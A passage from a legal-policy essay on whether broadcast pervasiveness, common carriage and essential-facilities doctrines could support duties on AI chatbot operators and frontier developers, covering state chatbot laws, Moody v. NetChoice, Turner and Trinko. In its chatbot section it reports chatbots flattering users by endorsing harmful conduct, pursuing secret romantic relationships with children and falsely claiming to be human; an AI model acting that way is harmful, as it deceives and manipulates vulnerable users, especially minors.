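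Under *Paxton*, a chatbot law is on fairly safe ground if it regulates sexual material, but the decision doesn't cover most of the other things that worry parents. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to create a new class of unprotected speech for children. It was not persuaded by California's argument that games are special because they are interactive.

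### Why chatbots might be more pervasive than radio

Chatbots arguably reach further into private life than radio did. They are available at any hour and respond to one person, often drawing on what that person has told them before. A parent in the next room could overhear George Carlin's monologue on the radio but not a typed conversation.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a staff analysis of a pending bill, collects much of the evidence. Roughly half of teenagers report using companion chatbots, and 11 percent use them daily. Some companions send unprompted notifications that restart a conversation the user had left. Research quoted in the analysis found that users often know they are not talking to a person and respond emotionally anyway, so a label saying "this is an AI" may have little effect.

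Flattery adds to the attachment. In one experiment the committee describes, AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than human answers did. People came to trust the flattering models more and wanted to use them again, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about parents' reports that chatbots with adult personas had pursued romantic relationships with children and told them to keep it secret. Other chatbots had reportedly claimed to be human and to feel abandoned when the child left. Several families have sued over teenagers' suicides, including that of a 13-year-old in Colorado. The lawsuits are allegations, and the committee also cites evidence that companion chatbots comfort people who have little human support. Still, if a few minutes of swearing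 on the radio justified special treatment, months of such conversations with a child would seem to justify it more easily.

Thayer (2026) argues for regulation in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, without citing *Pacifica*. Thayer reads *Paxton* broadly, to mean that if the government may restrict a product in the physical world, it may restrict the digital counterpart. The paper also borrows from "attractive nuisance", the tort rule that makes a landowner fence a swimming pool because children will be drawn to it. Under Thayer's proposal, chatbots would require user accounts, age checks and a link between each child's account and a parent's. Companies would also publish their assessments of risks to children. Thayer advises legislators to avoid rules about content, because most AI applications do not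 mainly distribute obscenity.

That advice is sound, but the broad reading of *Paxton* is optimistic. Texas could require age checks because it already had the power to keep certain material from minors. Thayer concedes that lawmakers would have to find a comparable power for chatbots and suggests the power to protect children from unfair or deceptive business practices. That might work, though it is very different from the power upheld in *Ginsberg*. Thayer also relies on a passage about parental authority at the founding from Justice Thomas's dissent in *Brown*, which no other justice joined.

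### The laws so far

By late August, the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted chatbot laws in 15 states. Many require regular reminders that the chatbot is not human. Washington requires them every three hours, or every hour for minors.

California's SB 243 goes beyond the limits on sexual material described earlier. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, chatbot operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind known minors every three hours to take a break. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A follow-up bill, SB 1119, passed the state senate 39–0. Unless a parent changed the settings, it would limit a child to two hours a day, delete the chatbot's memory of past conversations and stop notifications during certain hours. The notification limit is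 the closest provision in the new bills to the FCC's late-evening rule.

Some legislators would rather bar children from using companion chatbots. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in 2025 because it might have amounted to a total ban for minors. New York's legislature approved a ban in June 2026. Companies that offered companion chatbots to anyone under 18 would face fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). New York's governor had not signed the bill by late August.

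The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would make everyone prove their age before using a chatbot and would bar minors from some AI companions. It would also outlaw chatbots that encourage certain harmful conduct, with penalties of up to $100,000 per violation. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in the spring of 2026, and no floor vote has been reported since. John Coleman of FIRE objects in *Senate's Rush To Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (RealClearWire, 2026) that adults would lose their anonymity. Someone in an abusive relationship, for example, might not ask for advice if they had to show identification first.

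The House passed a wider child-safety package in June by 267 to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee has since advanced rival proposals, including some on chatbots, and several senators have called the House version "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

Some people who want safer chatbots do not support these bills. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms over age checks, content restrictions and bans. The scope of the bills is also disputed. The California committee thinks general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Gemini can count as companions, while McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology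 companies are seeking exemptions for some of their key products.

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a companion-chatbot law is constitutional. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech, but the case did not involve such a law and later settled. The closest rulings concern social media, and they conflict:

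- **California:** A federal judge refused to block a law on personalized feeds for minors, reasoning that such a feed is a "mirror" of the user's interests and not speech, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*.
- **Ohio:** A federal appeals court sided with the state over its restrictions on minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis (2026), in *netchoice*, criticize the ruling as a sign that *Paxton* is spreading beyond pornography.
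- **Nebraska:** A federal judge blocked age checks and parental consent but let stand a dashboard for parents, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

### Does a chatbot intrude?

The intrusion rationale in *Pacifica* depends on surprise. The father in the car did not ask to hear Carlin, whereas a chatbot user opens an app and types a question, which is much closer to dialling the number in *Sable*. But users do not choose every answer. A child who wants help with a story may find the conversation turning sexual, and because developers cannot fully predict what a model will write, no warning can describe it in advance. An unprompted notification is even more intrusive. A narrow rule about unexpected sexual content or unprompted notifications could rest partly on *Pacifica*.

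The pervasiveness rationale fits the more serious harms less well. Stevens was worried about harm done before a listener can turn off the broadcast, but emotional dependence builds up over weeks of conversations that the user wants to have. Dependence is a problem of product design, which consumer protection or product liability law describes better than intrusion does.

The concern about children's access fits chatbots better, but broadcasters faced special rules partly because they could not tell a child from an adult, and chatbot operators increasingly can. OpenAI has begun to predict its users' ages. From 2027, a California law will let parents set a phone or computer to send apps the child's age bracket. OpenAI and Meta offer parental controls, and Character.AI has announced a ban on users under 18.

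Parents may never switch these tools on, and a child can borrow an adult's account. But *Playboy* suggests that low take-up alone will not persuade a court to allow a broader restriction. As age checks improve, a chatbot becomes more like the bookshop that can turn a child away. That makes it easier for a state to defend an age check for sexual material under *Paxton*, but harder to defend any rule that would change what adults can read in order to protect children.

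Wide reach alone has never justified such a rule for adults. Telephones were in nearly every American home when the Court decided *Sable*, and most households with televisions had cable long before *Playboy*. *Pacifica* protected adults from unwanted material at home, but it relied on *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), which let householders tell a company to stop sending them mail without limiting what their neighbours could receive. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Court had already held that a state may not reduce adults to reading only what is fit for children.

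### Which duties follow

Pervasiveness can support a narrow content duty to protect minors. A rule against sexual material is the safest version, and it would rest more on *Ginsberg* and *Paxton* than on *Pacifica*. It would probably last, because it depends on the audience's age rather than on the state of technology. A rule against encouraging self-harm has at least as strong a moral case but weaker precedent, since such speech is not obscene and *Brown* makes it hard to treat it as if it were. To defend that rule, a state might have to satisfy strict scrutiny or persuade a court that the output is not protected speech. For adults, the rationale supports very little, and a duty to balance political opinions would regulate the kind of content that Justice Stevens distinguished from indecency in *Pacifica*.

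The *access duty* gets no help either, since the new laws mostly restrict who may use a chatbot.

Pervasiveness is the wrong kind of argument for the testing duty. Some child-safety bills do require a form of testing, but only for harm to the person using the chatbot. SB 1119, for instance, would make operators assess the risks to children and submit to annual audits. If a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, the victims may never have used it, and it doesn't matter whether the person who asked was an adult or was at home. The rationale would also cover the wrong companies. A companion app can run on a small open-weight model and still seriously harm a child, while a frontier developer can keep its most dangerous model for internal use, where it has no public audience.

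## Common carriage: a duty to serve everyone alike

Scarcity and pervasiveness both led to rules about what broadcasters may put on the air. A common carrier, by contrast, has no say over what its customers send. Applied to a frontier developer, common carriage would amount to the access duty. Politicians have recently tried to extend common carriage from telephone companies to social media, and the courts' response is the best available evidence of how it would fare with AI.

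### Who counts as a common carrier?

The Communications Act's definition of a common carrier is of little help because it is circular: it includes anyone "engaged as a common carrier for hire". *Common Carriage's Domain* (Yoo, 2018) reviews the tests that courts and scholars have proposed instead and finds a problem with each.

The leading test is how a business presents itself to the public. It comes from two 1976 decisions, both called *NARUC v. FCC* after the association of state utility regulators that brought the cases. The federal appeals court in Washington said a carrier undertakes "to carry for all people indifferently". A business that makes "individualized decisions" about whom to serve and on what terms is not a carrier. The court therefore agreed with the FCC that operators of a new dispatch radio service, who would probably pick their clients, were not carriers. Yoo objects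 that a company can avoid carrier status under this test by announcing that it doesn't serve everybody.

Frontier developers are hard to classify under this test. Usually anyone with a credit card can open an account and pay the published price, which looks like an offer to the whole public. But large customers negotiate their own contracts, and a developer may sell its most capable model only to customers it has vetted. If courts began to treat developers as carriers on this basis, developers could respond by vetting more customers, which would reduce the public's access.

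Another test is whether the business has market power. The telephone monopoly fits this test, but Yoo points out that innkeepers, taxi drivers and truckers had carrier duties even though they had many competitors. Market power may still be a good reason to impose the duty, even if it does not explain who has owed it in the past.

A legislature can also declare an industry a common carrier. Texas did this in 2021 for the largest social media platforms, "by virtue of their market dominance". Congress could do the same for AI models. Such a declaration would probably be enough for an ordinary trade, but it raises difficulties when the business has free speech rights of its own.

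### What the carrier gets in return

Carriers of messages traditionally got some protection from liability for what they carried. A telegraph company usually could not be sued for delivering a libel, although a newspaper can be sued for printing one. In *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co.* (1974), New York's highest court held that the telephone company was not liable for a customer's recorded attacks on a bishop, which anyone could hear by dialling a number, because the company had not published them. It would be unfair to make a company carry every message and also pay for the harm the messages do.

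Section 230, part of a 1996 law, shields online platforms from most claims over what their users post, without imposing a common carrier's duty to accept every user or post. It is unclear whether Section 230 protects AI developers, because it covers information that someone else provided, and a model generates its own answers.

If Congress made developers serve everyone, they could reasonably ask for similar protection from liability. That trade would be worse for the public than it was with telephones. A telephone company can't do much to make its callers more truthful, so the public loses little by excusing it. But a developer can train a model not to help with crimes, and the risk of being sued gives it a reason to.

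### The attempt to make platforms carriers

The modern argument for treating platforms as common carriers draws heavily on Justice Clarence Thomas's concurrence in *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute* (2021). The case began when President Trump blocked critics on Twitter, and it became moot when he left office. Thomas agreed that the case was moot but wrote separately about the power of platforms such as Twitter, which had since banned Trump. No other justice joined his opinion. Thomas saw a fair argument that some platforms resemble common carriers, because they offer their services to the public and a few companies dominate the market. He also noted that Congress had given platforms immunity without a matching duty not to discriminate.

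Florida and Texas passed laws along these lines within months. Both came after the platforms suspended Trump following the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. The Texas Tribune (2024) describes the Texas law as a response to perceived bias against conservatives. Florida's law penalizes platforms for removing or hiding political candidates and "journalistic enterprises", according to ACLU of Florida's *Netchoice v. Moody*. It covers platforms with annual revenue above $100 million or more than 100 million monthly users (WUSF, 2024).

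The Texas law, HB 20, is closer to true common carriage because it protects every user. It applies to platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States and forbids them to "block, ban, remove, deplatform, demonetize, de-boost" or otherwise restrict a post because of its viewpoint. Two technology trade groups, NetChoice and CCIA, sued to stop both laws. According to their latest complaint in the Texas case, *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), the state defended HB 20 by arguing that platforms "act as common carriers" and can be made to publish speech they object to.

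The appeals courts disagreed with each other. In May 2022 the Eleventh Circuit kept most of the Florida law blocked. It reasoned that platforms had always moderated what users posted, and that a state cannot remove a company's First Amendment rights "merely by labeling it a common carrier" (quoted by the digital rights group EFF (2022)). Four months later the Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas law. It ruled that moderating content is not speech, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court orders new review of Florida, Texas social media laws* (2024).

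The Supreme Court decided both cases together in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), but formally it settled very little. The trade groups had brought facial challenges, which attack a law as a whole rather than one use of it. To win, they had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications were substantial compared with its constitutional ones. Neither appeals court had made that comparison. Both had focused on products like Facebook's News Feed and said little about private messages or payment apps, which the laws might also cover. The Court therefore sent both cases back.

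Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion nevertheless explained how courts should analyze the main feeds. It said that a platform that chooses and ranks other people's posts is making an expressive product, and that Texas may not interfere to get a mix it prefers. It is not the government's job, the opinion said, to decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression". The trade groups treat this passage as a holding, while Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed only with the result, called it nonbinding.

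The majority did not decide whether a platform could ever be a common carrier, and Thomas urged the lower courts to keep considering the question. The majority also left open how the First Amendment applies to a feed that gives users what they seem to want based only on their past behaviour, without applying any content standards.

Since then the cases have moved slowly. In Florida, the state argued that algorithms, not people, choose what users see. Judge Robert Hinkle rejected this in June 2026, reasoning that people write the standards and build the algorithms that apply them, so the First Amendment still covers a feed that mixes human and automated choices. Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey* (2026) quotes his order at length. *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he denied both sides'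 requests for a ruling without trial and set a bench trial for September. There appears to be no judgment yet.

The Florida and Texas laws have hardly been tried in practice. NetChoice's *Another Blow to Florida’s SB 7072* notes that Florida's law has been on hold since June 2021. In Texas, the Fifth Circuit let HB 20 take effect on May 11, 2022, but the Supreme Court put it on hold on May 31, according to the Reporters Committee, a press freedom group. The Texas case returned to the trial court in November 2024 for more fact-finding, which Masnick, in *netchoice v. paxton*, calls "a ton of busywork".

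### Why models might still qualify

*Moody* does not rule out common carriage for AI, because selling access to a model is different from curating a feed. Many customers are businesses that build their own products on the model. If a small company sells a legal research tool that runs on a developer's model, and the developer then launches a competing tool, the developer could cut the company off or slow its service. A duty to serve the company on the same terms as the developer's own tool would directly address this, and would regulate a commercial relationship more than speech.

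The argument about viewpoint is similar. If campaigns, churches and unions come to depend on AI for research and drafting, a developer could seriously weaken one of them by closing its account. People who would never want the government to edit a chatbot's answers might still think that no company should be able to weaken a lawful organization in this way.

A more radical version concerns distillation, training a new model on an existing model's answers. Developers commonly forbid customers to build competing models this way. In July 2026 a blogger who writes as vrypan compared this to a telephone company forbidding customers to use its lines to build a rival service. Under vrypan's proposal, developers could charge as much as customers would pay, but customers could do anything lawful with the answers they bought. The blogger accepts that prices would probably rise at first, because developers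 could no longer afford to sell below cost to customers who were copying their models.

In its 1968 *Carterfone* decision, the FCC stopped the Bell System from banning devices that customers attached to its lines, so long as the devices did not harm the network. Attaching a device did not give customers a copy of the network, whereas someone who distils a model gets part of what the developer paid to create, possibly without the safety training. A regulator could think that the copying and the possible loss of safety training justify some restriction, though protecting the developer from competition would be a poor reason by itself.

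The proposed access duty also does not limit the price a developer can charge. Yoo argues that equal treatment does little to protect rivals if the carrier can set any price. Suppose a developer spends $2 on the computing behind each subscriber to an app, and charges every app, including its own, $10 per subscriber. If both apps sell for $9, the rival loses $1 on each subscriber. The developer's app also records a $1 loss, but the company as a whole takes in $9 and spends $2. It has treated both apps equally and can still drive its rival out of business. This is why telephone carriers also had to charge just and reasonable rates.

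### Viewpoint audits

Some politicians want to check AI systems' answers for political bias instead of guaranteeing access to the systems. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act, which was still a draft in late April. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes yearly independent audits of "high-risk" AI systems for viewpoint discrimination and bias based on political affiliation, with reports to the Federal Trade Commission. Under the draft, federal agencies could buy only models developed under principles that include ideological neutrality. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Blackburn presents the audits as a protection for conservatives and says the bill would make AI platforms "promote viewpoint diversity".

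Whether such an audit resembles common carriage depends on what it measures. An auditor could run a fairly ordinary test for discrimination between customers by sending identical requests from accounts that appear to belong to a Republican and a Democrat, and checking that both get equally good help. Or the auditor could ask the model about two politicians and judge whether it described them fairly. That test has no equivalent in common carriage, because nobody checks whether the calls on a telephone network are politically balanced. The auditor would need a standard for a balanced answer, and enforcing it would impose a content duty of the kind that *Moody* makes very difficult to defend. The procurement rule is easier to defend, because the government is choosing what to buy for its own use.

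Blackburn's draft also reverses the carrier's bargain. It would repeal Section 230 after two years and make developers liable for a wide range of harms, including financial loss and psychological anguish. That liability would give developers good reason to refuse more requests, whatever the customer's politics.

### Yoo's five conditions

Common carriage may work badly even where the law permits it. Yoo, writing about broadband, identifies five conditions under which it tends to succeed, and they are general enough to apply to AI models.

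**The product is a commodity.** To enforce equal treatment, a regulator has to know whether two customers bought the same thing. That is easy with water or electricity, and fairly easy with a traditional telephone call, which mainly needs a delay of less than 300 milliseconds. It is harder with AI models, which differ in accuracy, speed, the amount of text they can handle and the requests they refuse. These differences also make prices hard to control, because a developer could meet a price limit by running a cheaper, lower-quality version of its model, and customers might struggle to prove it. Studies of American cable television found that regulation reduced the nominal price, but that the quality-adjusted price rose.

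**The connection is simple.** AI models fit this condition better, at least for basic use. A customer's software sends text and gets text back, and switching to another developer may take only minor changes. But agents that use a company's files and tools need a much more complicated connection. When the FCC made AT&T give rival long-distance companies equal access to its local network, the complexity gave AT&T "a thousand ways" to obstruct them. Rivals complained of slow connections for new subscribers and extra digits their customers had to dial. A developer could cause similar trouble by giving its own products new features a month early.

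**The technology is stable and uniform.** Frontier AI fails this condition. Regulators can base a carrier's prices on what its equipment originally cost or on what it would cost to replace today. The two figures are close if the technology barely changes, but with AI they could be far apart within a year or two, so the regulator's choice between them would largely determine the price.

A duty to share is easier to justify when the network is already built, but AI developers are still spending heavily on data centres and new models. Yoo warns that such a duty discourages this kind of investment, because rivals can wait to see which projects succeed and then demand access to them. The FCC worried less about this when it set rates for attaching wires to utility poles, since hardly anyone was going to put up a second set. The concern is stronger for frontier AI, because several companies are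 trying to build the next model.

Regulating a carrier's price is easier when demand for its service is steady, because regulators usually set the price by dividing the revenue the carrier needs by the sales they expect. A bad forecast can produce a large windfall or a large loss. Yoo describes small telephone companies that negotiated high fees for incoming calls when they received few, then attracted free conference-call and chat lines. At one company, incoming traffic rose from 15,000 minutes to 6.4 million in five months. Demand for an AI model can change just as abruptly when a competitor releases a better one.

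AI models partly meet the second condition and fail the other four. This is a serious argument against full telephone-style regulation with regulated prices, but a weaker one against a simple ban on cutting off competitors, because several of the difficulties come from setting prices.

The conditions are also better for predicting whether regulation will run smoothly than for judging whether it is worth having. Congress made telephone companies common carriers in 1910, when the network was still so incomplete that nobody could call from New York to San Francisco. Yoo leaves open how much weight each condition deserves, and accepts that an unregulated market might perform badly enough to justify clumsy regulation.

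### When the model refuses

Common carriage is hardest to apply when a developer refuses a lawful request for safety reasons, a problem telephone companies hardly ever faced. Suppose a small security firm asks a model to write a working attack on a flaw in hospital software. Hospitals hire such firms to find weaknesses before criminals do, and the work is lawful with the hospital's permission. The developer refuses because its safety policy allows this help only for firms it has vetted, and it has not vetted this one.

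The result depends on how Congress words the duty. A strict version would require the developer to fulfil every lawful request. A milder one would forbid only *unreasonable* discrimination, as the Communications Act does for telephone carriers. Under that version, a regulator would ask whether the firm wanted the same service as other customers, whether the developer treated it differently, and whether the developer had a good reason.

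| Why the developer refuses | Strict duty | Milder duty |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital has not agreed, so the attack would be a crime | May refuse | May refuse |
| The firm has permission, but the developer has not vetted it | Must help | May refuse, if all firms face the same checks |
| The firm passed the checks, but competes with the developer's own security product | Must help | Must help |
| The firm passed the checks, but its owner criticizes the developer in public | Must help | Must help |
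| The developer refuses this request from everyone | Must help | Probably may refuse |

The first row is the lawful-use exception. HB 20 has one too, which lets platforms remove unlawful expression and certain threats and incitement. But the exception covers only part of what safety policies are for. Asking how to make a virus spread more easily may be legal, and a developer would still have excellent reasons not to let its model answer. The developer also can't tell from a typed request whether the hospital has really agreed.

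The refusal in the last row breaks the developer's duty if the developer is selling answers to any lawful question. If it is selling a model with known limits, it is not discriminating between customers, because everyone gets the same product.

Railways have faced a similar problem. In 2009 Union Pacific asked the Surface Transportation Board, the federal railway regulator, to excuse it from quoting rates to carry chlorine over long distances through large cities. It argued that an accident was unlikely but could be ruinous. The Board ruled that the railway had to quote the rates, because a common carrier can't refuse a lawful shipment simply for being dangerous.

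That ruling is easier to accept because detailed federal safety rules govern chlorine transport. No comparable rules specify which questions an AI model may safely answer, so the developer's own policy has to set those limits. A strict carrier duty could require a large developer to break the safety framework that SB 53 obliges it to follow. Common carriage gives no reason to impose the testing duty, but it would be reckless to impose a strict access duty without something like it.

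### Composing an answer is different from carrying a message

The railway comparison is limited because a railway carries chlorine but doesn't make it. The security firm sends the model a couple of sentences and wants back a program that did not exist before. A telephone company forced to connect two hackers would only be carrying their words, whereas the developer would be supplying the attack. Under the definitions in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, a model also looks like a lightly regulated information service, because that category covers "generating" information.

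A duty to answer would therefore go further than HB 20, which only required platforms to host posts written by others. vrypan would reply that a developer sells computation and that the customer is responsible for the result. That fairly describes a cloud company that rents out chips and runs whatever software the customer brings, but it is less convincing for a developer that has trained its model to answer some questions and refuse others. Carriage may thus suit companies that rent out compute better than those that build models, although Yoo notes a widespread belief that it would harm cloud computing too.

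The most defensible access duty for AI models would govern who can get an account and on what terms. A developer would have to accept every lawful customer, publish its prices and usage policy, and apply the same safety checks to competitors and critics as to anyone else. The model could still refuse dangerous requests. Because the developer would keep control over what the model says, this duty would be much easier to defend under *Moody* than a duty to answer. It would not help users who think the model's answers are biased, and a developer could still charge its rivals more than they can afford.

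## Essential facilities: opening a bottleneck to rivals

A developer that treats every customer alike can still ruin a competitor that depends on its model. Antitrust law addresses this problem through the essential facilities doctrine, under which a monopolist may have to share something its rivals need to compete. The doctrine grew out of disputes over bridges, power lines and telephone exchanges, and lower courts have accepted it much more readily than the Supreme Court has.

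### From a bridge to a telephone exchange

In the 1890s, railways could move their cars across the Mississippi at St. Louis by two bridges or a ferry. The financier Jay Gould and several railways had set up a company in 1889 that eventually controlled all three. Congress had tried to keep the second bridge independent by barring shareholders of other bridge companies from owning it, but later repealed the restriction.

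In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this combination was illegal, largely because of the city's unusual geography. A unified system had real advantages, so the Court left it intact and ordered the owners to let other railways use it on equal terms. It threatened to dissolve the combination if they failed to. The owners' agreement had already promised equal terms but gave outsiders no way to enforce them.

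In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), a single company owned the power lines and sold electricity to small towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some towns tried to set up their own utilities, the company refused to sell them wholesale power or carry other suppliers' power over its lines. The Supreme Court ruled that these refusals violated the Sherman Act, the main federal law against monopolies.

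Neither decision used the phrase "essential facilities doctrine". Project DISCO's *Antitrust in 60 Seconds* traces the name to a 1977 appeals court case, *Hecht v. Pro-Football*. The best-known version of the test comes from the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983). MCI sold long-distance service but needed AT&T's local network to reach its customers. AT&T insisted on making the connections at customers' premises, although its internal study had found that this would require redundant equipment, worsen service and raise costs.

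Stanford's *The AT&T Breakup* lists the four elements that MCI had to prove:

1. A monopolist controls the facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
4. Providing access is feasible, or the monopolist has no legitimate business reason to refuse.

*The Essential Facilities Doctrine* criticizes the test as circular. The four elements are supposed to determine whether a facility is essential, but a court has to believe that it is essential before it can find that they are met. The antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda asked whether anyone wanted to assume "that everything we have is up for grabs".

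### Why the Supreme Court is wary

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required Verizon, long the local telephone monopoly in New York, to lease parts of its network to rivals and process their orders. In late 1999, Verizon failed to fill many of those orders. It paid $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to the rivals. A law firm that bought local service from AT&T, one of those rivals, then sued Verizon under antitrust law.

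The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the law firm in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Court had never recognized the essential facilities doctrine and did not need to accept or reject it in this case. He doubted that forced sharing was generally a good idea, because it may discourage both the monopolist and its rivals from building anything new. He wrote that it also makes judges act as "central planners" who set prices and terms, and makes competitors negotiate with each other, which can lead to collusion.

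Scalia added that the doctrine would not have helped the law firm anyway, because it applies only when a rival has no access, and the 1996 Act already required access and empowered regulators to enforce it. If Congress passed a similar law for AI, antitrust suits over access would be harder to win.

The Court left a narrow exception. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three of Aspen's four ski areas cancelled a joint ticket with the fourth, then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at the full retail price. That refusal suggested that it cared more about damaging the rival than about the money. Scalia also pointed out that the Aspen company and Otter Tail had each refused to sell a rival something they already sold to others, whereas Verizon's network parts were not for sale before the 1996 Act. That distinction could help an AI company whose cloud provider cuts it off, because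 the provider already rents out computers.

Even so, the exception is hard to use. Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, sets out the three-part test that a federal court applied in *FTC v. Facebook*. The monopolist must have dealt with the rival voluntarily before, must already sell the product to similar customers, and must be giving up short-term profit in a way that makes sense only as a means of harming competition. One conceivable business reason can therefore defeat the claim. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) argues that the Supreme Court is to blame because it told lower courts to defer to monopolists about whom they deal with.

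### Access rules set in advance

A legislature can require sharing without proving that anybody has abused a monopoly. Besides unbundling, the 1996 Act required the old local monopolies to sell rivals finished service at wholesale prices for resale, and to let rivals install their own equipment in the monopolies' buildings. The U.S. Supreme Court called the Act "much more ambitious than the antitrust laws" because it aimed to eliminate the monopolies, while the Sherman Act only forbids companies to gain or keep a monopoly unlawfully.

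But the Act did not specify which parts of their networks the companies had to lease. It required the FCC to consider whether rivals would be impaired without them. The Supreme Court rejected the agency's first approach in 1999, and a federal appeals court rejected later versions in 2002 and 2004. The FCC then ended the requirement that had let rivals serve ordinary households entirely over leased equipment. In 2005 two of the old Bell companies agreed to buy AT&T and MCI, which had been among the biggest users of that arrangement.

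Congress can require a monopolist to give rivals access to a facility without proof that it behaved badly, but someone still has to define the facility and set a price for access. The FCC spent about eight years on this for a telephone network whose basic parts hardly changed. An agency that drew up a similar list of AI facilities would have to revise it with every generation of chips and models.

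### How must-carry survived

Access rules can also be challenged under the First Amendment if the bottleneck carries speech. The best precedent for upholding them is the pair of *Turner* decisions on cable television, in which a rule based on market structure survived such a challenge.

The cable operators argued that must-carry was like the Florida law in *Tornillo*, which forced newspapers to print candidates' replies. In 1994 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the rule interfered with their choice of channels, but it distinguished cable operators from newspapers. A newspaper with a local monopoly could not stop its readers from buying another paper, whereas a cable operator owned the wire into the subscriber's television and could silence a competing channel "with a mere flick of the switch".

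The rule also did not depend on what stations said. Any full-power local station could claim a channel, whether religious or secular, English or Spanish, and an operator could not reduce its obligations by changing its own programmes. Florida's law, by contrast, applied only to papers that had criticized a candidate. Because must-carry was neutral in this way, the Court did not apply strict scrutiny. The government asked the Court to go further and apply rational basis review, arguing that must-carry was just antitrust law for one industry. The Court refused because a law that singles out part of the press always requires closer review than that.

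Intermediate scrutiny required the government to prove its case, and in 1994 it could not. Its main evidence was an FCC survey in which about a fifth of cable systems said they had dropped or refused a local station at least once. Nobody had established how many of those stations the systems soon restored, or whether the stations had lost money as a result. The trial court then spent 18 months building a record of tens of thousands of pages.

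By 1997 the U.S. Supreme Court had much more evidence to consider. Only one percent of communities had more than one cable system. The ten largest operators had increased their share of subscribers from just under 42 percent in 1985 to nearly 54 percent in 1989. Many of these operators owned channels that they would rather show than local stations, which competed with them for advertising. One study found that 1,261 stations had lost their place on a cable system for at least a year.

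There was also good evidence on the other side. During the years without must-carry, 31 stations closed and 263 opened. The majority asked only whether Congress had drawn a reasonable conclusion from substantial evidence, not whether that conclusion was correct. It said that Congress did not have to wait for the stations to fail before acting.

The burden turned out to be small. Operators met 87 percent of their obligations with spare channels, and 94.5 percent of systems did not have to drop any programming. The operators suggested that stations could bring antitrust suits instead, but the majority thought these would be too slow and expensive for a small broadcaster. An AI start-up that has lost access to its cloud provider could make the same argument.

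The Supreme Court upheld must-carry by five votes to four, and Justice Stephen Breyer, who supplied the fifth vote, refused to rely on the argument about fair competition. He was concerned that the 40 percent of households without cable would have fewer programmes to watch if local stations declined. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the dissenters, objected that the rule was far too broad for a competition measure because it protected stations even when an operator had dropped them for reasons that weren't anticompetitive.

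The rule therefore survived because cable operators physically controlled other speakers' access to the audience, the rule applied regardless of what those speakers said, and the government could show serious harm to stations and little burden on the operators' own speech. The rule also needed Breyer's vote, which he based on protecting viewers who had no other source of television. No majority held that preventing unfair competition would have been enough to uphold it.

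Courts can also use *Turner* to reject an access rule. In 2000 a federal judge in Florida struck down a Broward County ordinance that required cable companies to open their broadband networks to rival internet providers. Burstein (2004) explains that judges who follow *Turner* can treat open-access rules as restrictions on particular corporate speakers and then require an in-depth economic inquiry into them.

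A chatbot looks more like the newspaper than the cable system, because a user who dislikes one chatbot can open another in a browser tab. The company that controls a phone's operating system has more power over rivals, since it can keep their assistants from reading the screen or opening at the press of a button. Congress would have a better chance of defending a rule that gave rivals access to those phone functions than one that gave them access to the model itself.

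### Chips, cloud capacity and models

Brookings describes AI's bottlenecks as economic and "more subtle" than the physical ones in telecommunications. The four elements of the *MCI* test give different results for each part of the AI industry.

**Advanced chips** largely satisfy the second element, because a new factory takes years to build, costs billions of dollars, and requires expertise that very few companies have. The first element is plausible for Nvidia, the leading designer, although Google and Amazon also design AI chips. The third element is harder to meet, because Nvidia makes its money by selling chips to developers, and a developer waiting for chips faces a shortage rather than a refusal to sell. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, has even less reason to exclude anyone, because it does not design chips or train frontier models of its own. Supplying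 chips is feasible, but during a shortage a court could give one company more only by giving another less.

Access to **cloud capacity** is clearly feasible, because cloud companies already rent out computers. Some of them have a motive to refuse it to rivals, because they also build models or own stakes in companies that do. But several large providers compete, and a well-funded developer can build its own data centre, as Elon Musk's xAI did in Memphis in 2024. A plaintiff would therefore have to show that one provider had become dominant or that several had acted together, as the railways did in St. Louis.

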